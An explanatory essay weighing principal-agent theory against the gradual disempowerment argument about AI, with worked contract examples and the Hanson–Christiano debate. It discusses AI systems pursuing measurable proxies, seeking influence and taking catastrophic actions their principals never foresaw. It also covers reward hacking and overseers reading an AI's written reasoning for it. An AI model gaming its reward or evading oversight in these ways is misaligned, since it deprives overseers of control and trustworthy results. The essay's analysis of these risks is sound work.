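# Gradual disempowerment and principal-agent theory: does delegating to AI raise problems that agency theory already covers?

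## What agency theory and gradual disempowerment each claim

Agency theory, a part of economics and political science, studies what happens when one party delegates work to another whose aims or knowledge differ from its own. Economists developed it in the 1970s with companies, insurance and employment in mind. Gradual disempowerment is a much newer idea, from research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It is the claim that people could lose their influence over economies, states and culture by handing more and more work to AI, without any sudden takeover. Since both ideas concern delegation, a sceptic may suspect that gradual disempowerment only restates agency theory with AI as the worker.

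### An investor and her agent

Suppose an investor puts $100,000 of savings into an account that an AI system trades for her. She states what she wants (growth, nothing reckless, no tobacco shares) and the system picks the trades. In agency theory, she is the principal, who sets the terms and on whose behalf the other party works. The AI system is the agent, which does the work with some discretion. A program that buys the same index fund on the first of every month has no such discretion, so it is a tool rather than an agent. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Governing AI Agents*. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, what the agent should report and when it should stop to ask.

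The investor faces two information problems. Before she signs up, she cannot tell whether the system is any good with an account like hers. Economists call this hidden information. It leads to adverse selection, because a buyer who cannot tell good agents from bad ones may well end up with a bad one. Once the system is trading, she cannot observe its conduct and must infer it from her balance, but a good year may only mean that the market rose. This is hidden action, also called moral hazard. Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), in *Agency Theory*, list trial periods, tests and hard-to-fake credentials as remedies for hidden information, and monitoring or pay tied to results as remedies for hidden action.

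Watching an agent work helps less than one might expect. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI systems that do financial research, describes a user who sees a model quote a loan condition word for word from a hundred-page filing. She reasonably infers that the model's recommendation takes the condition into account. The study points out that she may be wrong, because a system can find and display a fact and still make the same judgment it would have made without it.

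The standard remedy, pay tied to results, is easiest to follow with a human trader. Suppose careful research costs him effort worth $3,000 a year. With research, the account has a good year with probability 0.8; without it, 0.5. The investor can observe only whether the year was good. A flat fee gives him no reason to do the research, since he collects it either way, so she offers a bonus B for good years and nothing for bad ones. He will do the research if

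0.8B − 3,000 ≥ 0.5B,

which works out at a bonus of at least $10,000. This is the incentive constraint: the agent must do better, or at least no worse, by acting as the principal wishes than by deviating. He must also do at least as well as he would by refusing or leaving, which is the participation constraint. If he could clear $4,000 elsewhere, then 0.8B − 3,000 must reach 4,000, and a bonus of $8,750 would be enough. The investor has to satisfy both conditions, so she pays the $10,000, and he expects to end up $1,000 above the least he would have accepted, a surplus that economists call an agency rent.

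A bonus also exposes the trader to luck, and a cautious trader wants compensation for that. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, a review for management scholars, says the formal theory centers on the trade-off between the principal's cost of measuring what the agent does and her cost of shifting risk to the agent by paying for results.

### What delegation costs

The usual measure of what a principal loses through all this comes from two economists. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service, handing over some authority to decide. If both sides look after their own interests, they reasoned, the agent will not always act in the principal's. Agency cost is the sum of three things:

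1. The principal's spending on monitoring, which they understood broadly enough to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules.
2. The agent's spending on assurances, or "bonding": what it lays out to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that she will get compensation if it does.
3. The residual loss, which is the value the principal still loses after all the monitoring and assurances that were worth paying for.

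Suppose the investor pays $300 a year for an independent check on her account. The company behind the trading system pays $200 for insurance that compensates her if the system breaks her rule against recklessness. The trades still earn her $500 less than the best decisions for her would have. The agency cost is the total of these three amounts, $1,000.

That sum compares delegating with having an ideal agent, not with the investor trading alone. She might have fallen $4,000 short by herself, in which case delegating saves her money. She also accepts some of the residual loss deliberately, because another dollar of checking isn't worth spending once it saves less than a dollar. Jensen and Meckling argued similarly that a manager who fails to maximise a company's value may still be part of an efficient arrangement. So a positive agency cost does not show that anybody made a mistake, or that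 the principal should not have delegated.

They also thought the problem was very general, and found it in universities, unions, government bureaus and cooperatives, and even in their own co-authorship of the paper. Whether it extends to software is partly a matter of wording, since their definition refers to persons. American agency law is stricter, and its leading restatement, which Kolt cites, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But the economic theory applies whenever an agent has discretion, results can diverge from what the principal wants, and the principal cannot see everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the three costs to AI agents on that basis, with the example of a support agent that is told to resolve tickets quickly and closes them unresolved.

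### The assumptions of the standard model

In 2005 the political scientist Gary Miller set out six assumptions behind what he called the canonical principal-agent model. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, go through them one by one to see how well they fit AI in public administration. Applied to the investor, they are:

1. The agent affects the principal's outcome. The trades move her balance.
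2. Information is unequal. She sees returns and has to infer conduct from them.
3. Preferences differ. A human trader may want less work, or more commission, than suits her.
4. A unified principal moves first. There is one investor with one set of wishes, and she lays down the terms before the agent acts.
5. Both sides reason ahead. Each knows the rules and knows that the other knows them, so she can work out how the agent would respond to any contract and choose her contract accordingly. Game theorists call this backward induction.
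6. The principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agent accepts or walks away, and nobody haggles.

The principal in this model knows too little but is otherwise in a strong position. She has a single set of goals, foresees the agent's response, and sets the pay. The trader's bonus was exactly $10,000 because of those advantages; a trader who could bargain would have held out for more.

This is an idealisation even among people. In experiments that Whitford, Bottom and Miller describe in *The (Negligible) Benefit of Moving First*, principals could have pressed their advantage but made large concessions toward an equal split. Agents were sometimes willing to punish principals.

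Wuttke and colleagues conclude that each assumption applies when governments deploy AI, but parts of their own discussion don't fit that conclusion well. They grant that AI systems lack intentions, and trace the difference in preferences to skewed training data and badly specified goals. They also come close to conceding that governments cannot make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because outside vendors and standardised tools limit the terms a government can set, and a government that has let its own experts go may struggle to renegotiate.

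### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns deliberate misuse, or a system that deceives its makers and then seizes control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to a similar end that needs no coordinated grab for power by machines. They use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to economies and states as well as to AI. Calling a society aligned in this sense does not make it just. Their argument has six core claims:

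1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, shape the collective future. At present they broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
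4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did and widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can spread. Economic power buys influence over regulation, for example, and favourable regulation creates more economic power.
6. If misalignment grows, above all in several systems at once, the likely end is disempowerment. People could no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and in the extreme case could not keep themselves alive.

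The gradual disempowerment argument depends mostly on the distinction between explicit and implicit control. The investor has explicit control when she closes her account, boycotts a company or votes for a party that promises to regulate trading systems. Implicit control is harder to see because nobody exercises it on purpose. Businesses cater to her because she has money to spend, and she has money mainly because somebody needed her work. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labour at around 60% for over a century. On their account, an ordinary shopper can count on finding coffee because a long chain of people got paid to supply it and the shopper got paid for something else. If AI does the work, by default the money no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

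Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about states and culture. A state needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even an autocrat needs some acquiescence from them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens. Ideas and customs have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on, and those that badly damaged a community tended to disappear along with it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many economies, states and ideologies have done terrible things, but they argue that dependence on people limited the harm these could do.

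*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition pushes people to give up close oversight of AI. Companies that insist on it lose business to those that don't, and decision-makers who resist the pressure eventually lose their positions to others who give in. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks, a shift that growth figures hide. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford.

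This argument rests on mechanisms and historical analogy, and some of its claims are better supported than others. States' past dependence on taxpayers and soldiers is well documented. It is much harder to establish how much of the present alignment of societies comes from that dependence and how much from elections, law and habit, because no society has yet run without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues say that people overlook implicit alignment for the same reason, since they have never seen its absence.

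### The charge of redundancy

An economist could describe much of this in the terms of agency theory. Voters are a collective principal, a group of people who must act together to instruct or dismiss their agent, the government. Shareholders have the same relationship to managers. When the government or the managers delegate work to AI, they become principals in turn. At each step, the principal knows less about the work than the agent does and gets a little less than it wanted. If gradual disempowerment is no more than this, economists and political scientists have studied it for fifty years.

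The economist Stephen Ross and the political scientist Barry Mitnick independently proposed theories of agency in 1973, four decades after Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how the owners of large companies lost control to managers. Susan Shapiro's survey for sociologists, *Agency Theory* (2005), traces how the idea spread from economics to business schools, political science, law and sociology.

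The sharpest version of this objection predates the work by Kulveit and colleagues. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which human control over the levers of power gradually becomes less effective as machines pursue goals that are easy to measure. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano was describing agency failure, and that he knew of nothing in the agency literature that supported failure on such a scale. He counted 234,000 papers on Google Scholar with the keyword "principal-agent". Hanson allowed that some special feature of the relation between humans and AI might change this conclusion, but said that those who claim it does need to argue for it.

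Other writers take up the same idea more constructively. Kolt classes the difficulty of getting AI agents to pursue their users' goals as one of the "evergreen agency problems". *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) urges researchers who build teams of AI agents to use economists' models when an agent has private information and goals that conflict with the principal's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more cautious. It says most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expects that to change once agents act for many different people, organisations and other agents.

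If agency theory already covers the problems raised by gradual disempowerment, anyone worried about them can look up the remedies and take some comfort from the many past cases in which delegation left principals better off. Otherwise, those cases are a poor guide to what will happen when people delegate to AI.

But the charge is also too easy to support. Gailmard (2013), in *Principal Agent Models of Legal Institutions*, describes agency theory as a family of models, not one overarching theory. With enough freedom to choose assumptions, an economist can describe almost any relationship as one between principal and agent. Eisenhardt reports that microeconomists had called one branch of the field tautological. Describing a situation afterwards achieves much less than predicting how it will turn out or knowing what to do about it. Kolt, for example, finds the agency framework excellent for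 diagnosing the problems of AI agents but doubts that its usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on them.

### Three questions for each claimed difference

A fair test therefore has to look at the claimed differences between AI agents and human ones individually. Each of them faces the same three questions:

1. Does it only change a number in the theory?
2. Does it break an assumption that some version of the theory has already relaxed?
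3. Does it reverse a conclusion?

Suppose that the trader's careless trading now produces a good year 70% of the time instead of 50%, so that results are weaker evidence of whether he did the research. The bonus needed to get him to do it rises from $10,000 to $30,000. This is a change of number, because the inequality is the same and only an input has changed. The effect could still be ruinous, and the investor might well give up on having the research done. A difference of this kind would support the charge of redundancy, since people could use the existing theory to work out how bad things would get once somebody had measured the input, but it wouldn't offer much comfort.

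Existing models already relax most of the obvious assumptions of agency theory. Anesi and Buisseret replace the single principal with a group that must agree on what to offer an agent with lasting private information. Han and Xiong (2025) drop the usual assumption that the principal can fully commit to the contract she offers. Eisenhardt describes versions in which the principal and agent have no conflicting goals, and the only remaining problem is how to share risk. So the existence of many voters, or of governments that break their promises, is not an objection to agency theory. A difference that breaks several assumptions at once would be harder to model, because a model that relaxes one assumption often relies on the others to reach an answer.

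The most serious finding against agency theory would be one that reversed one of its conclusions. Eisenhardt, drawing on the literature, proposes that an agent is more likely to serve the principal's interests when the principal has the information to verify its behaviour. Evidence that better information left principals with less control would reverse that proposition. In the canonical model, the principal could always have kept the work, so she delegates only when she expects to gain by it. To overturn this conclusion, a critic would have to show that principals who delegate willingly, and who foresee how their agents will behave, can still end up worse off than if none of them had delegated.

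## Whether agency theory limits how much harm capable agents can do

If principals delegate only when they expect to gain, delegating to AI should leave people better off, however capable the AI becomes. Robin Hanson argued something close to this in his reply to Paul Christiano.

In the first part of Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, machine learning makes societies much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. For example, persuading Bob to vote for Alice is easier than helping him work out whether she deserves his vote, because a persuader can try many messages and count the votes. Over time, companies drift towards manipulating their customers, and police forces towards keeping complaints down. In the second part, training produces some systems that try to expand their own influence, and people may discover this only when many of these systems fail at once.

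### Hanson's argument

The argument of *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* has four steps:

1. An AI that works for people is their agent. It uses real resources, so somebody has to pay for it, and it may earn an agency rent.
2. Rents and losses grow roughly in step with the value of the work. People who delegate twice as much get about twice as much, and lose about twice as much compared with having a perfect agent.
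3. Economists have not found that smarter agents are worse agents, all else equal. Their models typically assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents and losses still come out modest.
4. Christiano needs losses so large that people end up catastrophically worse off than before, so the burden of argument falls on him.

Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to help run the kingdom but can't follow everything they do. He thinks it far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter advisers, and suspects the child would do better. He agrees that some things make agency harder, such as noisier results, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but he doesn't list intelligence among them.

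Few people dispute that delegating to AI can create principal-agent problems. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), for example, treats a badly specified AI objective as one.

The claim that losses grow in proportion to value is more of a working assumption, which Hanson calls plausible but does not derive. Suppose people delegate work worth $100 billion and lose $10 billion of that to agency problems. If they then delegate ten times as much and lose ten times as much, their gain rises from $90 billion to $900 billion, and delegating more always leaves them better off. But if the loss grows with the square of the scale, it reaches $1,000 billion, which equals the value of the work and leaves no gain.

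Losses can also jump. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it from useful work to raising a score the owners don't care about. Diversion leaves less useful AI for people to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which limits diversion because the agents also put some value on profit. But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. Because that loss would cut profits but not the agents' scores, the agents have less reason to do useful work as it becomes more likely. With some parameter values, the same economy can settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates allowed only one outcome, with fairly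 low diversion. Those estimates are weak evidence about the real economy, but the model is a counterexample to the idea that losses must grow smoothly with scale.

Hanson's point about intelligence is correct but doesn't fully support his conclusion. Christiano replied that the usual models assume perfectly rational principals as well as perfectly rational agents, so an economist can't use them to find out what happens when one side becomes smarter than the other. A commenter under *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, another response to Hanson, suspected that the agents in these models also have very few actions to choose from. If a trader can decide only whether to do his research, for example, perfect reasoning gives him little advantage.

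The reassuring result is also built into the assumptions of the usual models. A principal who foresees everything and could have kept the work instead of delegating it never accepts a harmful arrangement, however clever the agent.

Christiano expected economists to treat a smarter agent as one with more private information, which would raise agency costs in the usual way. Hanson answered that only certain private information causes trouble, such as information about the agent's own ability and effort, and he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of it. He added that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents exist, and that the agents in them don't earn huge extra rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, he replied with search results and three papers. The reader reported that in all three papers, either the agent was the limited party or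 both sides were equally limited.

### Ordinary rents and later harm

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the agency literature to see how far it supported Hanson. They asked Christiano whether his scenario needs enormous agency rents, and he said it doesn't. On his account, rents of the usual size make AI systems collectively richer, and people are no longer the only superpower. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. But people's share of influence over the future still shrinks, and they care about that as well as their wealth.

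Rents don't have to be large to shift the share of wealth that AI systems hold. Suppose, for illustration, that rents are 10% of each year's output and AI systems save all of them, while people save a tenth of the other 90%. AI systems then save 10 for every 9 that people save. Ignoring returns on those savings, they get slightly more than half of the new wealth, even though people still receive nine-tenths of the income. However, people own AI systems and can switch them off, so the systems might not be able to keep any rents. Carlier and Davidson suggest looking at historical cases in which enslaved people earned rents.

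Agency rent is therefore a poor measure of total harm. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who buys a gun with her earnings and later shoots the principal. The size of her rent does not reflect that harm. Agency models can help estimate how much an agent gains from the work, but they don't cover what the agent does with the money afterwards.

Hanson did not accept how Christiano described his own essay. He told Christiano that the essay was clearly about agency failures, since it discussed subtle persuasion and people getting what they measure instead of what they want. He added that the fear of losing relative wealth was very old. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading of the original wording was reasonable. They also reported a doubt from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who said that since the industrial revolution people seem to have relied on more and more proxies and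 pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better.

Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that diverging interests and imperfect monitoring guarantee agents some rent. Wei Dai, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed to a standard model that has both features but no rent, because the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The investor in the earlier example could likewise remove her trader's $1,000 rent by paying him $9,000 in a good year and charging him $1,000 in a bad one, if he had the money and didn't mind the risk. Carlier and Davidson changed their text to say that AI agents *could* get some rents. It is an open question how large these would be. Complex, opaque tasks tend to push rents up, while competition among agents that anyone can copy cheaply would push them down.

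### What the models leave out

After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson knew of only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They didn't describe how they searched, so the count is rough. One of the theorists, Takuro Yamashita, told them that economists could have modelled such principals but mostly hadn't because of the questions they were studying. Economists who study flawed reasoning in contracts usually consider a sophisticated company dealing with a customer or worker who makes mistakes in reasoning.

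Carlier and Davidson also found that slightly changing a model's assumptions about how effort affects results can completely change the best contract. The textbook *Contract Theory* says economists have very few general results about what such contracts look like. Hanson's finding of "modest rents" therefore comes from particular models of particular jobs and may not carry over to AI.

For catastrophic harm, the most important gap is that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose a government rewards an AI system for removing carbon dioxide from the air, expecting it to capture and store the gas, but the system finds a chemical reaction that works faster and indirectly kills everyone. The economist Daniel Garrett, discussing a case like this with Carlier and Davidson, said that such a model is easy to write down and that economists may have paid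 it little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against reading the literature as showing that such incentives cannot arise.

Carlier and Davidson concluded that more models of unaware principals would not help much. This kind of catastrophe depends on people overlooking a dangerous action, and a modeller has to assume at the start whether they will.

Hanson disagreed in a reply collected in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, saying that real agency relations surely contain plenty of unawareness already. He argued that if models without it failed to explain a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to fill the gap. So either the unawareness that comes with AI differs in kind or scale from ordinary unawareness, or models of it would be worth having, and he put a mild burden on those who think such models worthwhile to produce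 them. He didn't mind that the models' conclusions would follow quickly from their assumptions, since the same is true of supply and demand. He also said he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano and had only made a claim about the burden of proof.

Asking for models is reasonable. But appealing to the burden of proof doesn't answer Garrett's point, because a model that assumes people are fully aware is no evidence that they will be.

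### Models of unaware principals

Economists have since built some of the models Hanson asked for. In Auster and Pavoni (2024), *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, an agent knows about options the principal has never heard of and decides which to reveal. The principal then lists the options the agent may use, and the agent picks one after privately learning what the job requires.

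Suppose a manager buys machines for a director. His ideal size for the next machine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she always wants one 10 units smaller. Only he will learn his ideal size. If she knew about every size, she would let him choose anything up to 80. If she has never heard of the sizes around 80, Auster and Pavoni's formulas imply that he should hide the sizes between about 72 and 88 from her. She then permits everything up to 72, plus 88, which is as close to 80 as any other size she knows of.

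The agent gets bigger machines this way, and the principal's expected loss rises by about 10% (if losses grow with the square of the error). But if she chose the size herself, without his information, she would lose almost nine times as much. This fits Hanson's view quite well, since the better-informed agent gains at her expense but she should still delegate.

Some evidence supports this. In related work on about 1,400 Italian retail investors, Auster and Pavoni found that less knowledgeable investors reported seeing fewer products, and that these products seemed more extreme.

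The loss stays small because the director lists the actions the manager is allowed to take. If she listed only the forbidden ones, he would be free to take any action she hadn't thought of, including a very harmful one, and would have no reason to tell her beforehand. An AI agent with a broad goal and a few prohibitions is closer to this second case.

Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who doesn't know how much a supplier's costs might vary. If she overlooks the possibility of high costs, a high-cost supplier will tell her, because otherwise she won't offer a price he can accept. If she overlooks only the possibility of low costs, no supplier tells her, and she goes on overpaying. They also report a finding by Lei and Zhao that less aware principals delegate a large set of projects. If that held for AI, people might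 delegate the most to it in the areas they understood least.

An older result is more encouraging. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by the worst that could happen. Suppose she pays him a third of the output and knows of one action that would give him 400 on average. He will do something else only if it gives him at least 400. She receives two for every one he gets, so she can count on at least 800 whatever he does. In general, if his share is α and the known action is worth V to him, her guarantee is

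(1 − α)/α × V.

Carroll proves that no other kind of contract guarantees the principal more than the best contract that pays the agent a fixed share of output. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains that with fixed shares, any action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal, even if she did not know the agent could take it.

But the proof assumes that output never falls below zero. Suppose the agent discovers an action that yields 3,000 half the time and loses 10,000 the other half, and he doesn't have to share the losses. His expected payoff is 500, which is more than 400, so he takes it. The principal's expected loss is 4,000. The guarantee also requires that the output in the contract is what she wants, and in the first part of Christiano's scenario it isn't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly describes how the measured reward can improve while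 the underlying reality gets worse if an agent's ability to optimise grows faster than people's ability to oversee it.

A principal may also learn from experience, though this helps her only if she survives the first action she didn't foresee. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022), a principal hires one agent after another and, if she can see what each one does, discovers actions she hadn't known were possible.

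In these models, the principal is unaware of some possibilities but reasons well about the ones she knows. The models don't cover the case Christiano had in mind, where she also reasons much less well than the agent.

### Enforcement

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson that permitted lists and profit shares work only if somebody enforces them. The child monarch reminded him of Edward V of England, who was deposed at twelve by his protector, the future Richard III, and probably murdered. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that Hanson had looked at economics but left out politics, and so had considered only cases where strong institutions punish agents who go too far.

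A commenter pointed out that a list of deposed children proves little by itself, since advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. If children lost their thrones no more often than adults, that would be some evidence that the gap in ability between ruler and adviser doesn't matter much, but nobody in the discussion had the figures. Another commenter objected that Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, while Christiano's worry was better understood as the chance that at least one powerful AI turns dangerous.

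Carlier and Davidson agreed that most agency models assume enforceable contracts, but did not think this defeated Hanson's argument. They said people can plausibly enforce contracts with AI systems about as smart as themselves, and could use powerful AI to police other AI. If enforcement failed, they said, people would promptly notice and stop using AI. A reader of their review doubted that this would happen promptly. Gradual disempowerment is a further reason for doubt, because Kulveit and colleagues expect whoever stops first to lose out to competitors, and the institutions that enforce contracts may also change.

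### What this leaves of gradual disempowerment

Christiano's answer to the child-monarch example came closest in the exchange to describing gradual disempowerment. He wrote that the child is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to advisers as the contest becomes too complex for a child to understand. Each concession may be sensible given what the neighbour is doing, and the advisers may all be loyal. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely risks involve a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

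Hanson's argument doesn't rule this out, because it compares a principal who delegates with the same principal if she had refused. Both monarchs may pass that test and still end up worse off than if neither had delegated. Carlier and Davidson mention a similar case, in which competition, perhaps in wartime, leads principals to accept a serious risk of catastrophe that leaves humanity worse off. They would assign this case to public economics, as a harm that principals impose on third parties.

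Pinter's model has a mild version of the same problem. The owners correctly foresee what their own AI agents will do, but each ignores how their investment affects the risk everyone shares. Under certain conditions they install too much AI, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. This doesn't show that people would be better off with no AI, and in a two-sector version Pinter finds an example in which the market invests too little in one sector.

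People who expect gradual disempowerment can't assume that smarter agents are worse for whoever hires them. The director in the machine example benefits from her secretive manager, and principals may benefit from very capable AI if they know their options, can enforce their terms and face no rivals. People who expect gradual disempowerment have to base their case on situations where one of those conditions fails, or on effects outside the contract.

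Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. Hanson compares a future with vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to obey the law and respect property. In a very rich world, even a modest income would buy them a comfortable place. Kulveit and colleagues would call those retirees relatively disempowered, even if they were comfortable. They would also ask why the law should keep protecting people whose work and taxes nobody needs.

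## Hidden action and the cost of monitoring

Hanson called the rents in agency models modest. Their size depends mainly on how well the principal can tell work from shirking, and a small example shows how they change when an agent becomes harder or easier to watch.

Suppose a job is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The principal sees only whether the job succeeded, not whether the agent made the effort. The agent gets 0 if he turns the job down, and both are risk-neutral. His pay can't be negative, so she can't fine him for a failure. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out this hidden-action model, though not with these numbers.

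If she could see his effort, she would pay him 10 for it and keep 80 − 10 = 70 on average. Since she can't, she offers a bonus b for success, and he makes the effort if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.5b.

The smallest bonus that works is 33.3. She pays it in 80% of cases, which costs her 26.7 on average and leaves her 53.3. After the cost of his effort, the agent earns a rent of 16.7, which is the whole difference between 53.3 and 70.

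The rent of 16.7 leaves the principal with little reason to pay for effort. She could pay nothing, let the agent shirk and still collect 50 on average, so paying for effort gains her only 3.3. If a shirker succeeded 55% of the time instead of 50%, the bonus would have to be 40 and she would keep 48 on average. She would then do better to pay nothing and collect 55, so the agent would shirk even though effort would add 25 in value at a cost of 10.

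Part of the market for AI fits this model because the agent is a company. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study firms that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Customers see the answer and the bill but not which system wrote the answer, so the seller can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. Earlier research they cite found this hard to detect from the answers alone. They propose paying the seller for measured quality. Dütting and colleagues suggest something similar for an AI marketing agent, where a brand might pay based on profit or audience engagement instead of the amount of text. Both proposals pay a business that wants the money, so they don't address AI systems that have no use for pay.

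### What a check is worth

Now let the principal buy a check that catches a shirking agent half the time and cancels his pay. A shirker collects the bonus only if the job succeeds anyway and the check misses him, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The condition becomes

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.25b,

so the smallest bonus falls to 18.2 and the principal's return rises to 65.5. The check is worth buying if it costs less than about 12.1. All of that gain comes out of the agent's rent. Even a perfect check would be worth only 16.7, and if monitoring costs more than that, she should put up with the rent.

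The same calculation works for any check. Let c be the cost of effort, and let r be a shirker's chance of collecting the bonus divided by a worker's chance. The least she can pay on average and still get effort is

c / (1 − r).

Without the check, r is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the check halves it. If the check also raised false alarms that cancelled the pay of one honest worker in ten, its value would fall only slightly, from 12.1 to 11.3.

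These figures assume that the principal checks every job. Failed jobs earn no bonus, so the principal can wait for the result and check only the successes, which makes each check worth up to 15.2. Saig and colleagues build their contracts on this principle. A customer first does a simple check of an answer, such as its length or keywords, and then decides whether to pay for a proper evaluation by a person or another AI system. They prove that finding the best inspection rule, or even approximating it, is computationally intractable in general but manageable when the seller has only a few systems to choose from.

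Checking can also cost as much as it saves. In one of their examples, good work costs the seller 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, but the customer can only tell it from bad work through an inspection that costs another 1. A customer who pays for both spends 2 on work worth 2 and gains nothing.

In theory, the principal can inspect only a small random share of successes without raising her average payment. Suppose she inspects 1% of them and pays only when an inspection finds nothing wrong. The bonus has to be about 1,818, but her average payment is still 14.5. Saig and colleagues show that a customer could keep making inspections rarer and prizes larger without limit. They consider this unrealistic, because a customer may be unable to commit to an inspection rate, and because inspections usually lead to deductions rather than prizes. If the principal has to pay the same bonus for successes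 she doesn't inspect, checking half of them at random saves her 7.8 in pay, compared with 12.1 for checking them all.

### Which signals belong in a contract

The check helps because its result depends on what the agent did. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) shows more generally that a signal belongs in the best contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's action that the outcome of the work doesn't. Tying pay to an uninformative signal only adds risk, and because Holmström's agent dislikes risk, he would have to be paid more to take the job.

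The signal can be about the job's conditions rather than the agent. Suppose conditions are favourable for half of all jobs, and the job then succeeds 100% of the time with effort and 90% without. In unfavourable conditions it succeeds 60% of the time with effort and 10% without. The average success rates are still 80% and 50%. Success in good conditions is weak evidence of effort, so the principal should pay only for success in bad ones. A bonus of 40 is enough to motivate effort, her average payment is 12, and she keeps 68 on average. She has recovered most of the agent's rent without watching him, by using information about conditions he can't control. An investor does something similar when she compares her trader's results with the market index.

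Dütting and colleagues report a theorem by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz that payment for results cannot induce an action if some cheaper action, or a cheaper mixture of actions, produces the same pattern of results. In the formula, r is then 1, and no finite payment is enough. If an agent can produce something that looks like good work on every available measure, at lower cost to itself, no payment based on those measures will get it to do good work.

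### Rewarding what the principal can measure

Most jobs take more than one kind of effort. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed such jobs in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), where one example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. As an invented illustration, suppose the teacher has ten hours a week, and the value of his work is 4 × (hours of test practice) × (hours of everything else). On a flat salary he has no reason to favour either, so he splits his time evenly, as the school asks, and his work is worth 100. If a bonus for scores leads him to spend eight hours on practice, the value falls to 64, and if he spends all ten, it falls to zero, even though the school is paying him more than before.

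Holmström and Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for the agent's effort and the principal can measure only some of them, the best bonus for the measured tasks may be small or even zero. Another way to protect the unmeasured tasks is to divide the job, so that one agent does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. If the tasks support each other, the problem disappears, because rewarding one increases effort on both.

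This qualifies the 1979 result, which assumed a single kind of effort. A test score is still informative about teaching, and the harm comes from basing teachers' pay on it, not from the school knowing it.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google ran into a version of the teacher's problem while training an AI system. Developers often train such a system by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it to make high-scoring behavior more common. The score works roughly like a bonus, whether or not the system wants anything. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of reward hacks.

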